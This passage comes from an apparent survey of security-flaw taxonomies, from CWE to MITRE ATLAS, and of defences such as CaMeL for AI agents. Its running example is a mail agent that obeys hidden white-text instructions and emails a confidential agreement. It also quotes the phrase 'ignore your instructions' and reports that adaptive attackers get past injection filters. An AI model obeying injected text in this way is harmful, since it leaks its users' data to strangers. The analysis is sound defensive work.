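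Weber and colleagues made a similar reply in 2005. They dealt with the problem of viewpoint by always taking the flawed system's viewpoint and treating the operating system as part of that system, which removes several rows of the table. They agreed that a flaw can change class with the level of abstraction, but denied that this is necessarily a defect in a taxonomy. In their example, a security hole results because the programmer who writes a component and the programmer who uses it understand its vague documentation differently. Either programmer could be responsible, and the flaw can have more than one class because people can detect and fix it in more than one way.

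Bishop himself gave up the requirement that each vulnerability belong to a single class. *Vulnerabilities Analysis* presents a new scheme in which a vulnerability can belong to several classes, and it treats this overlap as desirable. Because a flaw can come from both the code and the environment, the analyst asks a separate yes-or-no question about each possible cause. For the mail agent, the answer would be yes for each of the three weaknesses, and nobody would have to decide which was the real cause.

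The questions still need well-defined terms. Bishop rejects the term "coding fault" because one can call any environmental fault a coding fault by arguing that the program should have checked its environment. Counting also becomes more complicated, because one incident may have several causes. An organisation can count how many of its incidents involved excessive permissions, but it cannot add that number to the counts for other causes without counting some incidents more than once.

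The critique also applies to classification by technique, because an attacker's method can be described at different levels. The stranger who wrote to the mail agent used white text on a white background. That is a form of indirect prompt injection, and more generally it could be called deception. An analyst who had to choose one of these labels would face the same problem Bishop had with `fingerd`.

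### From Seven Pernicious Kingdoms and PLOVER to CWE

By 2005, companies were selling tools that searched code for security flaws, and they needed names for the flaws the tools found. Two new classifications that year took opposite approaches.

Tsipenyuk and colleagues wrote *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* to teach programmers, and gave up theoretical completeness for categories that programmers would quickly understand. A "phylum" is a specific type of coding error, and a "kingdom" is a group of phyla with a common theme. The seven kingdoms are input validation and representation, API abuse (misuse of the interfaces through which programs call each other), security features, time and state, errors, code quality, and encapsulation. An eighth group covers the environment.

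Tsipenyuk and colleagues complained that earlier schemes were inconsistent about whether a category described a problem's cause or its effect. Yet when they classified a flaw in Adobe Reader, which copied data without checking that it would fit, they named it "according to the attack it enables", as a buffer overflow. They put the missing check in the name of the broader category, or kingdom, instead. Attack names were apparently hard to avoid in a scheme that programmers had to recognise. Tsipenyuk and colleagues considered lists of attacks and lists of coding errors both "valid and necessary", but thought coding errors more useful to the people who build software.

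The other classification was PLOVER (Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers), by Steve Christey of MITRE. MITRE had grouped vulnerabilities informally since it launched the CVE list in 1999, but MITRE's *History* says those groups were too rough to describe what code-checking tools could do. PLOVER sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into 290 types of weakness.

PLOVER became the basis of CWE, which MITRE first released in 2006. CWE also includes material from *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* and other lists. MITRE's *Sources* names nearly all the earlier schemes, including RISOS, Protection Analysis, Landwehr's, Aslam's and a Unix taxonomy that Bishop published a year before the critique. MITRE added hardware weaknesses in 2020 and has since added some entries for AI systems.

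CWE also inherited the faults of its sources. Christey (2008), in *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views*, describes an early list that many people had edited in turn, with inconsistent classifications, vague names and duplicate entries. Users could not always find the right entry and sometimes chose one by its name alone. Christey considered attack-oriented names part of the problem. For example, people could interpret "Mobile Code: Object Hijack" in several ways because it did not specify the weakness that made the hijacking possible. MITRE renamed the entry to describe the faulty code and kept "Object Hijack" as an alias. OWASP's "Agent Goal Hijack" also names an attack without specifying the weakness that makes it possible.

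### Levels, views and chains

Version 1.0 of CWE, in 2008, used three devices that together answer much of Bishop and Bailey's critique.

CWE gives its weaknesses different *levels of abstraction*. MITRE now defines four:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A mistake in its most abstract form | Incorrect calculation |
| Class | A mistake independent of any language or technology | Uncontrolled resource consumption |
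| Base | A mistake in enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent it | Failure to keep a file path inside a permitted directory |
| Variant | A mistake tied to a particular language, technology or kind of resource | A Java component wrongly declared open to remote access |

Christey shows how the team placed the last example. They removed the details specific to Java, which left a resource that more people can reach than the designer intended. This matched an existing class, "Exposure of Resource to Wrong Sphere". Because the example was a variant and the match was a class, the team also saw that a base entry was probably missing between the two. Classifiers don't have to choose between a specific label and a general one in such a hierarchy, because the general one contains the other.

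Levels do not fully resolve the `fingerd` example. An unchecked input is not a special case of a badly chosen protection domain, so an analyst cannot get from one to the other by adding or removing detail.

The catalogue accommodates different purposes and points of view through *views*, each a selection and arrangement of entries for a particular audience. The development view groups weaknesses by topics familiar to programmers, while the research view groups them by what the software does wrong and to which resource. The research view largely leaves out how people detect a weakness and when it entered the system, and is meant to leave out attacks and consequences. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* has its own view. The catalogue now has 54 views of 944 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *Chain Elements*.

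In *A Comparison of the CWE Development and Research Views* (2008), Christey judged three of these views by criteria that Howard had taken from Edward Amoroso, who wrote a 1994 security textbook. They require categories to be mutually exclusive (without overlap), exhaustive (covering every case), unambiguous, repeatable (so that different people reach the same result), accepted and useful, though Christey did not score usefulness.

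| Criterion | Seven Pernicious Kingdoms | Development view | Research view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | No | No | Yes |
| Exhaustive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unambiguous | No | No | Yes |
| Repeatable | No | No | Yes |
| Accepted | Yes | Yes | No |

The "yes" answers for the research view partly describe its goals. Christey admits that mutual exclusivity "has been difficult to accomplish", and entries in this view had 1.2 parents on average and up to three. The evidence for repeatability was informal, drawn from cases where two CWE team members had classified an issue the same way. Outsiders might well have agreed less often. Still, the table shows that the criteria conflict. Christey expected programmers to accept the two views with familiar categories, but people were also more likely to classify the same flaw differently in those views. A list of agent risks designed to be memorable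 may likewise be a poor basis for counting.

CWE also records *chains* of weaknesses. If a program miscalculates how much memory it needs because a number has grown too large for its format, it may later write past the end of that memory. CWE calls the miscalculation primary and the later error resultant, and gives this common pair its own entry. Christey reports that much of the classification work became simpler once the team learned to recognise chains.

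The `fingerd` flaw also looks less puzzling as a chain of steps. The program does not check the length of the name, so a long name can overrun the space reserved for it. The overrun changes the return address, and the machine then runs the attacker's data. Several of Bishop's competing classes are successive steps in this one event. The missing check comes first, but an analyst can record the other steps too.

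Even with chains, people can classify the same weakness differently. Christey discusses a Java weakness in which a clean-up routine omits a step the language requires. It could be a composite of two weaknesses, or a chain in which ignoring the specification causes the bad clean-up. MITRE has since withdrawn a view that listed the weaknesses found in chains, because any weakness can be part of one. MITRE's *CWE Videos* still list hierarchy, conflicting terminology and classification gaps among the catalogue's most important problems.

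### The Bugs Framework

Irena Bojanova of NIST has worked since 2014 on the Bugs Framework, a stricter alternative to CWE. In *Bugs Framework (BF)*, Bojanova (2024) argues that many CWE entries are imprecise, overlap, leave gaps, and do not make clear what causes what. *Towards a "Periodic Table" of Bugs*, an early description of the framework, criticises CWE's entry on command injection for not defining phrases such as "intended command".

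Bojanova's main example is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in software that encrypts internet traffic. Its CVE record gives the cause as a buffer over-read, meaning the program read past the end of a block of memory. Bojanova regards the over-read as the last step. The program first failed to verify a length supplied from outside, which moved a pointer beyond the block, and then read the wrong data. For lack of a better match, the US government's vulnerability database assigned Heartbleed a CWE entry that covers reading past either end of a block. Similar mistakes still occur. Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) reports that inexperienced analysts and language models sometimes guess a weakness from its impact.

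In the Bugs Framework, every weakness has one cause, one operation and one consequence:

(cause, operation) → consequence

If a program uses a pointer to already released memory to release that memory again, the analyst writes (Dangling Pointer, Deallocate) → Double Deallocate. Each operation belongs to only one class, so the classes cannot overlap. A vulnerability is a chain in which the consequence of one weakness becomes the cause of the next, until the last error allows a security failure. Harms such as disclosure and denial of service have a separate class.

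The framework defines the root cause as the start of the chain, usually a bug in code or in a specification. Fixing that bug resolves the vulnerability, while repairing a later link only mitigates it. Describing vulnerabilities as chains can make related cases easier to recognise. For example, Bojanova describes one chain of five weaknesses, called BadAlloc, that covers more than 25 similar CVE entries.

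Bojanova restores much of the uniqueness that Bishop gave up, but does so partly by definition, and an analyst must still decide where the chain begins. The framework also allows separate chains to converge on a failure that neither would have caused alone, and such a failure has more than one beginning. The mail agent's leak looks more like this kind of composite than a single chain, so it might need to be classified as one.

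The framework has been strongest on conventional programming errors. Bojanova (2026) reports that about 60% of the more than 200,000 CVE entries with CWE labels fall under two of its groups, input checks and memory. The stated aim is to make the framework the standard way to specify vulnerabilities, but it is unfinished. *BF Expressive Power* says it will be able to describe any software or hardware weakness "once fully developed".

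## Does classifying by technique help detection?

Most of the schemes from RISOS to CWE describe what is wrong with a program, which an analyst can find out by studying the program. People who guard a system in use usually have less information. "Detection" covers both *pre-release detection*, finding a weakness before anyone depends on the product, and *run-time detection*, noticing an attack on a running system. The two start from different evidence, so a classification that suits one may not suit the other.

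### What a log records

Run-time detection relies on logs. On an office computer, an *endpoint detection* product records events such as programs starting and files changing, and compares them with its makers' rules. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) describes a rule that looks for a Windows tool clearing the computer's event logs, but ignores a few cases that are usually legitimate. The product's makers labelled the rule "Indicator Removal", the ATT&CK technique of destroying evidence.

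In ATT&CK, removing evidence is a technique that serves the tactic of avoiding the defenders. The third level is the procedure, which is one observed use of a technique, for example by a particular group with a particular tool. MITRE takes procedures from verified reports of real intrusions and generalises from them to techniques.

Classifying by technique suits detection from logs because logs record what an agent did. The log of the mail agent that leaked the merger agreement could show that the agent read a message from outside, opened the agreement and sent it to a new address. MITRE's ATLAS entry *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes almost this sequence and gives sending email as one variant. The missing approval step leaves no trace in the log, so an analyst can't search for it during an attack, though an engineer can infer it later from the agent's design.

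Behaviour alone may not be enough either. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique ambiguous when its observable traces do not reveal whether the intent is malicious. Its example is looking up a computer's network settings, which attackers do during intrusions but which is not malicious in itself. A follow-up, *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026), recommends judging such actions by their context, including the chain of events around them. For example, a mail agent may send attachments all day, so an attachment that leaks data stands out because the user had asked only for a summary.

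### How MITRE builds and maintains the catalogues

MITRE built CAPEC around weaknesses instead of observed intrusions. An entry typically names the CWE weaknesses that the attack can exploit, although some entries, such as those on social engineering, have no counterpart in CWE. Most entries also give step-by-step instructions, divided into exploring for a target, experimenting to see whether it has the weakness, and exploiting it. Entries also have different levels of abstraction. In MITRE's *ATT&CK Related Patterns*, "Brute Force" is a meta pattern, the most abstract level. "Password Brute Forcing" is a standard pattern, and "Rainbow Table Password Cracking", which recovers passwords with a precomputed table, is a detailed one.

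The experimenting step helps people who test software before release. MITRE recommends CAPEC for training developers and for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. It recommends ATT&CK for hunting intruders and comparing network defences. A catalogue of attacks can therefore help people detect either flaws or intruders, depending on how its makers build it.

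MITRE appears to have stopped developing CAPEC. *CAPEC List Version 3.9*, with 559 patterns, is still the latest version, and MITRE's *News & Events* page dates it to January 2023. The last news item is from March 2023. Version 3.9 cross-references version 12 of ATT&CK, which has since reached version 20. It is harder to establish how many people still use CAPEC, but according to the news page, MITRE last added a company to its list of users in June 2022. By contrast, Virkud and colleagues found that detection products label nearly every rule with ATT&CK techniques.

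| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK, for company networks | Behaviour observed in real intrusions | 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (October 2026) |
| CAPEC | A way to exploit one or more weaknesses | 559 patterns (January 2023) |
| ATLAS | An attack on an AI system, from real use or research | 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques (November 2025) |

ATLAS accepts a wider range of evidence than ATT&CK. Its first large group of agent entries, 14 techniques and sub-techniques, came from a collaboration with the agent security company Zenity in autumn 2025. The two organisations adapted entries from Zenity's existing public catalogue of attacks on agents, which drew on Zenity's research and other published work. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a "maturity" field at the same time. The label "feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic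 setting, which lets analysts distinguish it from techniques that criminals already use.

Outsiders can propose new entries, and incident investigations also supply them. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team matched the events to techniques, diagrammed their sequence and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. This is a good argument for classifying by technique, because if many attacks pass through the same step, defenders can watch that step without knowing how each attack began.

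ATLAS is now growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project behind much of this work had helped add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques by April 2026, and that MITRE now releases a new version every month. The number of agent techniques in ATLAS depends on whether one counts general ones such as prompt injection, which also affects simple chatbots.

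CAPEC does not give consequences their own entries, so it has none for denial of service. MITRE's ATLAS does not follow this rule. For example, its entry *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* names both a harm and the means of causing it. This does little to hinder run-time detection, because a log records both the deletions and the tool used.

### Technique labels in detection products

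Virkud and colleagues studied the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. Both the products and ATT&CK have changed since then, so the figures are out of date, but they are still useful because they show how several companies applied ATT&CK to the same threats.

At the time, ATT&CK had 191 techniques. Carbon Black had at least one rule for 55% of them, Splunk for 52% and Elastic for 48%. When the researchers kept only the rules their makers rated high risk or above, Splunk's figure fell to 25% and Elastic's to 26%. (Carbon Black did not publish risk scores.) The number of rules per covered technique also varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while roughly a tenth of the techniques had a single rule.

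Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, and three researchers read the techniques' descriptions to find out why. For 21, the suggested detection method was ineffective, usually because it would raise too many false alarms, and MITRE acknowledged this for 14 of them. Another 13 targeted systems other than the computer on which the product runs. Eight took place on other people's platforms, as when an attacker reads a company's social media. A product could therefore claim full coverage only by adding poor rules.

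To check for agreement between products, the researchers found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that appear by name in the rules of at least two of them.

| Threats compared | Result |
|---|---|
| 37 threats named in at least two products | 19 had no technique label in common between any two products; 1 had identical labels |
| 9 of these, named in all three products | All three products agreed on 4 of 141 labels, or about 3% |

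Some of this disagreement may arise because each product watches for a different part of a hacking group's activity. But the researchers also found products that gave different labels to the same event. For example, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for detecting when someone ran `nslookup`, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. Elastic labelled this activity as a way for attackers to communicate with a machine they control, while Splunk labelled it as a way to steal data. An analyst investigating a break-in could therefore reach a different conclusion about the attacker's purpose depending on which product the company used.

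Either rule would still have caught the event regardless of its label, so inconsistent labels do not show that the products missed attacks. A MITRE staff member told the researchers that such diversity might even be good. The labels become harmful when people use them to measure protection. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure".

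Virkud and colleagues concluded that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but is a poor measure of what a product can detect. They have strong evidence that it is a poor measure. Their claim that it helps explain alerts depends more on practitioners' judgement, because the study did not compare analysts who had technique labels with analysts who didn't.

### Coverage is not protection

Later work has tried to replace the count of techniques with a more informative measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) starts from the coloured charts on which security teams mark each ATT&CK technique as covered or not. A technique may have several *implementations*, meaning different ways of carrying it out that leave different traces. For example, an attacker can make Windows run a program at a set time by using a scripting language, editing the system's settings directly or running the standard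 scheduling tool. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8, although the chart would mark the whole technique as covered.

Feffer also scores the quality of each signal. A signal is *robust* if attackers find it hard to avoid, and *precise* if it seldom appears in ordinary activity. These qualities can conflict. The name of a malicious file may be very precise, but an attacker can easily change it. An action that the attacker cannot avoid may also occur thousands of times a day in legitimate work.

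MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), where Feffer works, applied the method to 144 rules for Windows security logs. CTID's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. This supports the earlier criticism, though both come from research on conventional computers. In 2026, researchers who train software to assign ATT&CK labels to written reports still found the boundaries between techniques ambiguous and the data sets inconsistent with one another.

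Many companies still use the simpler measure. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports an analysis by the security company CardinalOps of more than 13,000 detection rules from hundreds of working SIEMs, which are systems that gather logs from across an organisation and search them for attacks. The figure doesn't mean that 79% of attacks succeed. Some of the missed techniques are rare, and others are nearly impossible to detect from logs. CardinalOps's chief executive uses the result to argue for more automation in detection, so the company has a reason to present the gap as a danger.

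In October 2025, MITRE replaced its single-sentence notes on detection with structured strategies, according to Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates*. A year later, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) listed 703 strategies for company networks, almost one for every technique and sub-technique. These strategies could remedy some of the vague guidance that Virkud and colleagues found, but the count doesn't show how well they work.

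### Lists that grow and go out of date

Attackers invent new methods, so a list of techniques is never finished. MITRE's *Updates* (2021) reported that ATT&CK had 188 techniques and 379 sub-techniques for company networks. By October 2026, it had about a fifth more techniques and a quarter more sub-techniques, which is manageable growth for five years. ATLAS grew faster, from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Part of that rise probably reflects known attacks that MITRE had not yet added. Still, an organisation that checked its defences against ATLAS in October had an outdated list by the end of the year.

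MITRE also reorganises existing entries. Its April 2026 release split the tactic "Defense Evasion" in two (*Updates*, 2026). As a result, the technique "Impair Defenses" was merged into a new one with a different number, and the website Hermes Codex told defenders to update any rules and automated responses that used the old number. "Impair Defenses" had been one of the ten techniques with the most rules in the products that Virkud and colleagues studied. A rule with an outdated label can still detect an attack, but a dashboard that searches for the new number will miss the alert. A company that does not convert its old records may also see a sudden fall in one technique and a rise in another, even though the attacks have not changed.

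With prompt injection, an attacker can also phrase the same instruction in endless ways. The stranger who wrote to the mail agent could have used another language, spread the instruction over several messages or presented it as a note from the legal department. A catalogue can add a sub-technique for each kind of disguise, but a filter trained on known disguises may miss a new one.

In tests in 2025 and 2026, researchers let attackers adapt to published filters. Filters that had stopped nearly all the injections in a fixed collection often failed once attackers could see which attempts got through and revise their wording. Both people and automated search programs got past most of the defences. The attackers in these tests often knew how the defence worked and had many attempts, whereas a stranger who sends one email gets little feedback. Filters may therefore stop many ordinary attacks,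 but a high score on known examples is weak evidence that they will stop a determined attacker.

Feffer's distinction between robust and precise signals helps show what remains useful. Suppose the company writes two rules for its mail agent. One looks for white text or phrases such as "ignore your instructions". This rule is fairly precise, but an attacker can avoid it by rewriting a sentence. The other looks for an attachment sent to a new address soon after the agent reads an outside message. This rule is more robust, because an attacker who wants the agent to email the agreement can't easily avoid it, whatever the hidden text says. But it will raise false alarms when people legitimately send files to new contacts, and it won't catch an attacker who gets the data out through a web request.

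Both rules detect a technique, so the objection that attackers can reword an attack endlessly applies much more to rules that describe what the attacker writes than to rules that describe what the agent does. The second kind works only if a company logs its agent's actions in enough detail. Shared rule formats for agents have started to appear, and Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, lists one called Agent Threat Rules among related projects.

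### Finding weaknesses before release

Classifying by cause has the advantage before release, when there may be no attack to observe. A code scanner reads a program without running it and looks for patterns that indicate a weakness. Many scanners attach CWE numbers to their results. If a program pastes a user's search text into a database command, the scanner can report CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, and point to the line, so the programmer knows what to repair. Naming an attacker's technique would add little, since the same faulty line may allow several attacks that nobody has tried yet.

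Even with a common vocabulary, a scanner can report a weakness in code that no attacker can reach, or miss one that depends on how two components interact. A further obstacle is that most security teams react to active threats because that is where the immediate risk lies, as the head of MITRE's CWE work acknowledged in an interview with Help Net Security. Teams with small budgets may put run-time detection first even if work before deployment would prevent more problems.

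An agent is partly ordinary software, and ordinary scanners can check that part for flaws such as a missing authorization check in a tool the agent calls or a password in its configuration. A reviewer can also compare the agent's permissions with its task. In the mail agent's case, the reviewer would have seen that summarising an inbox didn't require access to the shared drive, without having to devise a malicious email.

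Testers can't find a model's tendency to obey instructions in a document by reading code, so they have to run the agent and see what it does. They usually do this by attacking it, so their tests are organised by attack technique. The project that Cunningham and Dotter describe has produced playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. A tester can run the same attack against different models and compare the results.

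Such a test can reveal a weakness but cannot easily rule one out. If the mail agent follows one hidden instruction, the company knows the agent does not reliably separate instructions from data. If the agent ignores 500 of them, the company knows only that those 500 failed, and the studies of adaptive attackers suggest that another wording might succeed. A scanner can miss things too, but there are far fewer ways to paste text into a database command than to write an instruction that a language model will follow.

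A failed test also does not identify the cause by itself. If a test file reaches an outside address, the cause could be that the model follows injected instructions, that the agent has access to the drive, or that sending the file requires no approval. Testers can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. They can ask the agent directly, without an injection, to send a harmless file to a new address and check whether it requests approval. They can remove its access to the drive and repeat the attack. They can also plant a harmless instruction in a message, such as one to add a particular word to the summary, and see whether the word appears. They can then attribute each result to a weakness, even when they used an attack to find it.

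Agent testing tools can report permission problems and missing checks by root cause, because an inspection or a simple trial often gives a definite answer about whether they are present. The tools can also report a model's tendency to obey attackers' instructions as a root cause, but they can only estimate how often attackers will be able to exploit it, and the estimate depends on which attacks the testers thought to try.

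## Does classifying by root cause help mitigation?

For mitigation, the argument for classifying by root cause is that many techniques can exploit the same weakness, so removing the weakness stops them all, including ones nobody has invented yet. A defence against one technique leaves the weakness open to others. For example, if PHP-Nuke's developers had extended their filter to remove the comment marks that defeated it, the program would still have pasted users' text into its database commands.

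The same reasoning applies across products. MITRE notes that many vulnerabilities share one CWE entry as their root cause, regardless of vendor or programming language. Alec Summers, who leads MITRE's work on CWE, gives SQL injection as an example in TechRound's *Interview with Alec J Summers, Cyber Security Engineer at Lead*.

In April 2026, Summers told Help Net Security that fixing patterns of weakness also saves money. A company that treats each vulnerability as a separate event pays for alerts and patches every time the same weakness produces another one. He conceded that a security team cannot fix such patterns alone, because managers have to provide the engineering time, and he suggested starting with the most frequent or harmful ones. He gave no figures, and MITRE maintains the catalogue he was recommending. SQL injection and memory errors, which programmers have fought for decades,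 are better evidence.

### SQL injection and memory errors

The standard fix for SQL injection is the *parameterised query*. The program gives the database a command with a placeholder where the search text belongs, then supplies the text separately. The database works out the command's structure from the version with the placeholder. If an attacker types `name' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for an item with that exact name and probably finds none. The text never becomes part of the command, so the quotation marks have no special effect and the attacker gains nothing by disguising them.

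Programmers have had this repair for decades, but SQL injection persists. Injection, the category that includes it, ranked fifth in OWASP's 2025 list of web risks, down from third in 2021, according to CPO Magazine. The flaw persists partly because programmers have to apply the repair to each query, and a large program may have thousands. Most languages also let them build a query by pasting text together. Placeholders can stand only for values, so a programmer who lets users choose which column to sort by needs another safeguard, such as a list of permitted column names.

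Memory errors have a more encouraging record. A program makes such an error when it reads or writes memory it should not, as `fingerd` did when it accepted a name that was too long. C and C++ largely rely on programmers to avoid these errors, while the newer language Rust prevents most of them automatically. When Google began to support Rust in Android, memory errors made up about 70% of the system's high-severity vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *Google turns to Rust to remedy Android vulnerabilities*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the yearly number of memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024.

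Memory safety vulnerabilities also fell as a share of all Android vulnerabilities, from above 70% in 2019 to below 20% for the first time in 2025, according to Google's own account, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google concentrated on preventing these errors in new code, so it did not have to rewrite the whole system.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single flaw in about five million lines. Google found that flaw before release, and Android's memory allocator, which places guard areas around some blocks of memory, would have made it impossible to exploit. Google therefore still uses defences that limit the damage from memory errors.

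In both cases, engineers could tell from the root cause what to change. Google made more progress because Rust programmers get the safe behaviour by default and have to mark the code where they give up some of the protection, which is about 4% of Android's Rust code. With SQL, programmers have to choose the safe method for every query.

### OWASP's web list moves from symptoms to causes

OWASP reorganised its Top 10 of web application risks in 2021 to focus on causes. For example, it renamed "Sensitive Data Exposure" to "Cryptographic Failures". OWASP's entry *A02:2021* calls the old category "more of a broad symptom rather than a root cause". The new category covers 29 CWE entries, including hard-coded passwords and broken encryption algorithms, which programmers can look for in their code.

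Andrew van der Stock of OWASP told IBM that the project had data on about 515,000 applications and more than 700 CWE entries, and that some of its first groupings were too broad. He said exposure of sensitive data has many root causes, but people often focus on the symptom.

The new name is also narrower than the old one. The mail agent exposed sensitive data when it sent out the merger agreement, but better encryption would not have stopped the leak because the agent had permission to read the file. A team that wants to prevent such leaks now has to look under other categories, such as access control.

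The 2025 edition kept this approach. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), which reprints OWASP's introduction, says the project focused on root causes "as much as possible" but could not avoid some overlap. OWASP added two categories and merged server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, into "Broken Access Control". It also widened "Vulnerable Components" to cover the whole software supply chain, as *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025) reports.

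Some OWASP categories still aren't purely root causes. The security company Invicti considers "Injection" the only symptom left, and says OWASP kept it because injection flaws have so many causes. But the supply chain category also looks mixed, since OWASP's concerns there include malicious packages and compromised maintainers, according to Information Security Buzz, and these describe what attackers do.

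The ten categories are also broad, with 248 CWE entries between them, an average of about 25 each. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) counts 12 categories added over the list's history and only 7 removed, so OWASP had to merge some to make room. A programmer who has to fix "Broken Access Control" still needs a more specific label.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the new names led to better fixes. Cryptographic failures and injection each fell two places in the OWASP Top 10 between 2021 and 2025, and CPO Magazine reports that OWASP's researchers partly credit safer design and threat modelling. But a category can also fall because others have become more common.

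### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to do for agents roughly what parameterised queries do for databases. It builds on the software developer Simon Willison's proposal to use two language models. The *privileged* model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a *quarantined* model that has no tools.

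Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a summary or an address.
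4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks these tags and allows or refuses the call.

For the office worker who asked for a summary of her mail, the plan might look like this:

```
messages = get_unread_mail()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", messages)
show_user(summary)
```

The hidden sentence in the stranger's message might corrupt the summary. But the plan has no step that opens the shared drive or sends mail, and the quarantined model can't add one.

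Some tasks require sending something. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses a user who asks an agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes could make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent would follow the plan exactly and still send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's tags were added for this case. They mark the address as coming from an untrusted source, so the interpreter can apply a policy that blocks its use or requires the user's approval.

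CaMeL's quarantined model can still treat data as instructions. CaMeL fixes a weakness in the surrounding system that would otherwise let this error determine the agent's next action.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings, such as office work and banking. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in early tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29.9% of the harmless tasks, compared with 70.1% for an undefended agent. The main tests in that paper used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

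Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined the banking tasks more closely. CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but completed only 18 of 48 runs. It completed about twice as many with the policies off, but some attacks succeeded.

They also sorted the 144 task-attack combinations by whether the attack needed a step that the plan would never include. In 97 of them it did, so planning before reading untrusted text was generally enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within a normal plan, so stopping it also required policies. Those policies also block legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file.

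Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plans can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attackers succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Separating instructions from data doesn't solve this problem, because the user wanted the agent to follow the file.

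CaMeL seems to reduce task success less with stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on five models, without policies. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 on the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, it reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%.

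In all the remaining successful attacks, one agent put untrusted text into a message that the next agent treated as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore gave agents a separate channel for data, and no attack succeeded against the new version. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. The researchers warn that this result may reflect the benchmark's attacks, since in a large study, people who adapted their attacks beat every frontier model tested.

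Other successors in 2026 address different limits:

- CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running it. If the plan breaks a rule, such as one requiring approval before a certain action, the software describes the problem to the model so that it can repair the plan.
- Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker can still mislead such an agent with a fake cookie notice, because the plan already includes a step for closing such notices.
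- Microsoft released a related system, FIDES, for its Agent Framework in May. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the theory behind this kind of tracking.

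### Least privilege and filters

*Least privilege* addresses a different weakness, excessive permissions, by giving an agent only the access its task requires. *Progent* (2025) presents a system of rules for which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. A rule could, for example, keep the mail agent out of the shared drive while it summarises an inbox. The stranger could then not get the agreement from the drive, but might still get the agent to forward other messages.

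*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies several limits of Progent. Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, and it controls only tool calls, so it can't prevent a false summary. If a language model updates the rules during a task, hostile text could also lead the model to relax them.

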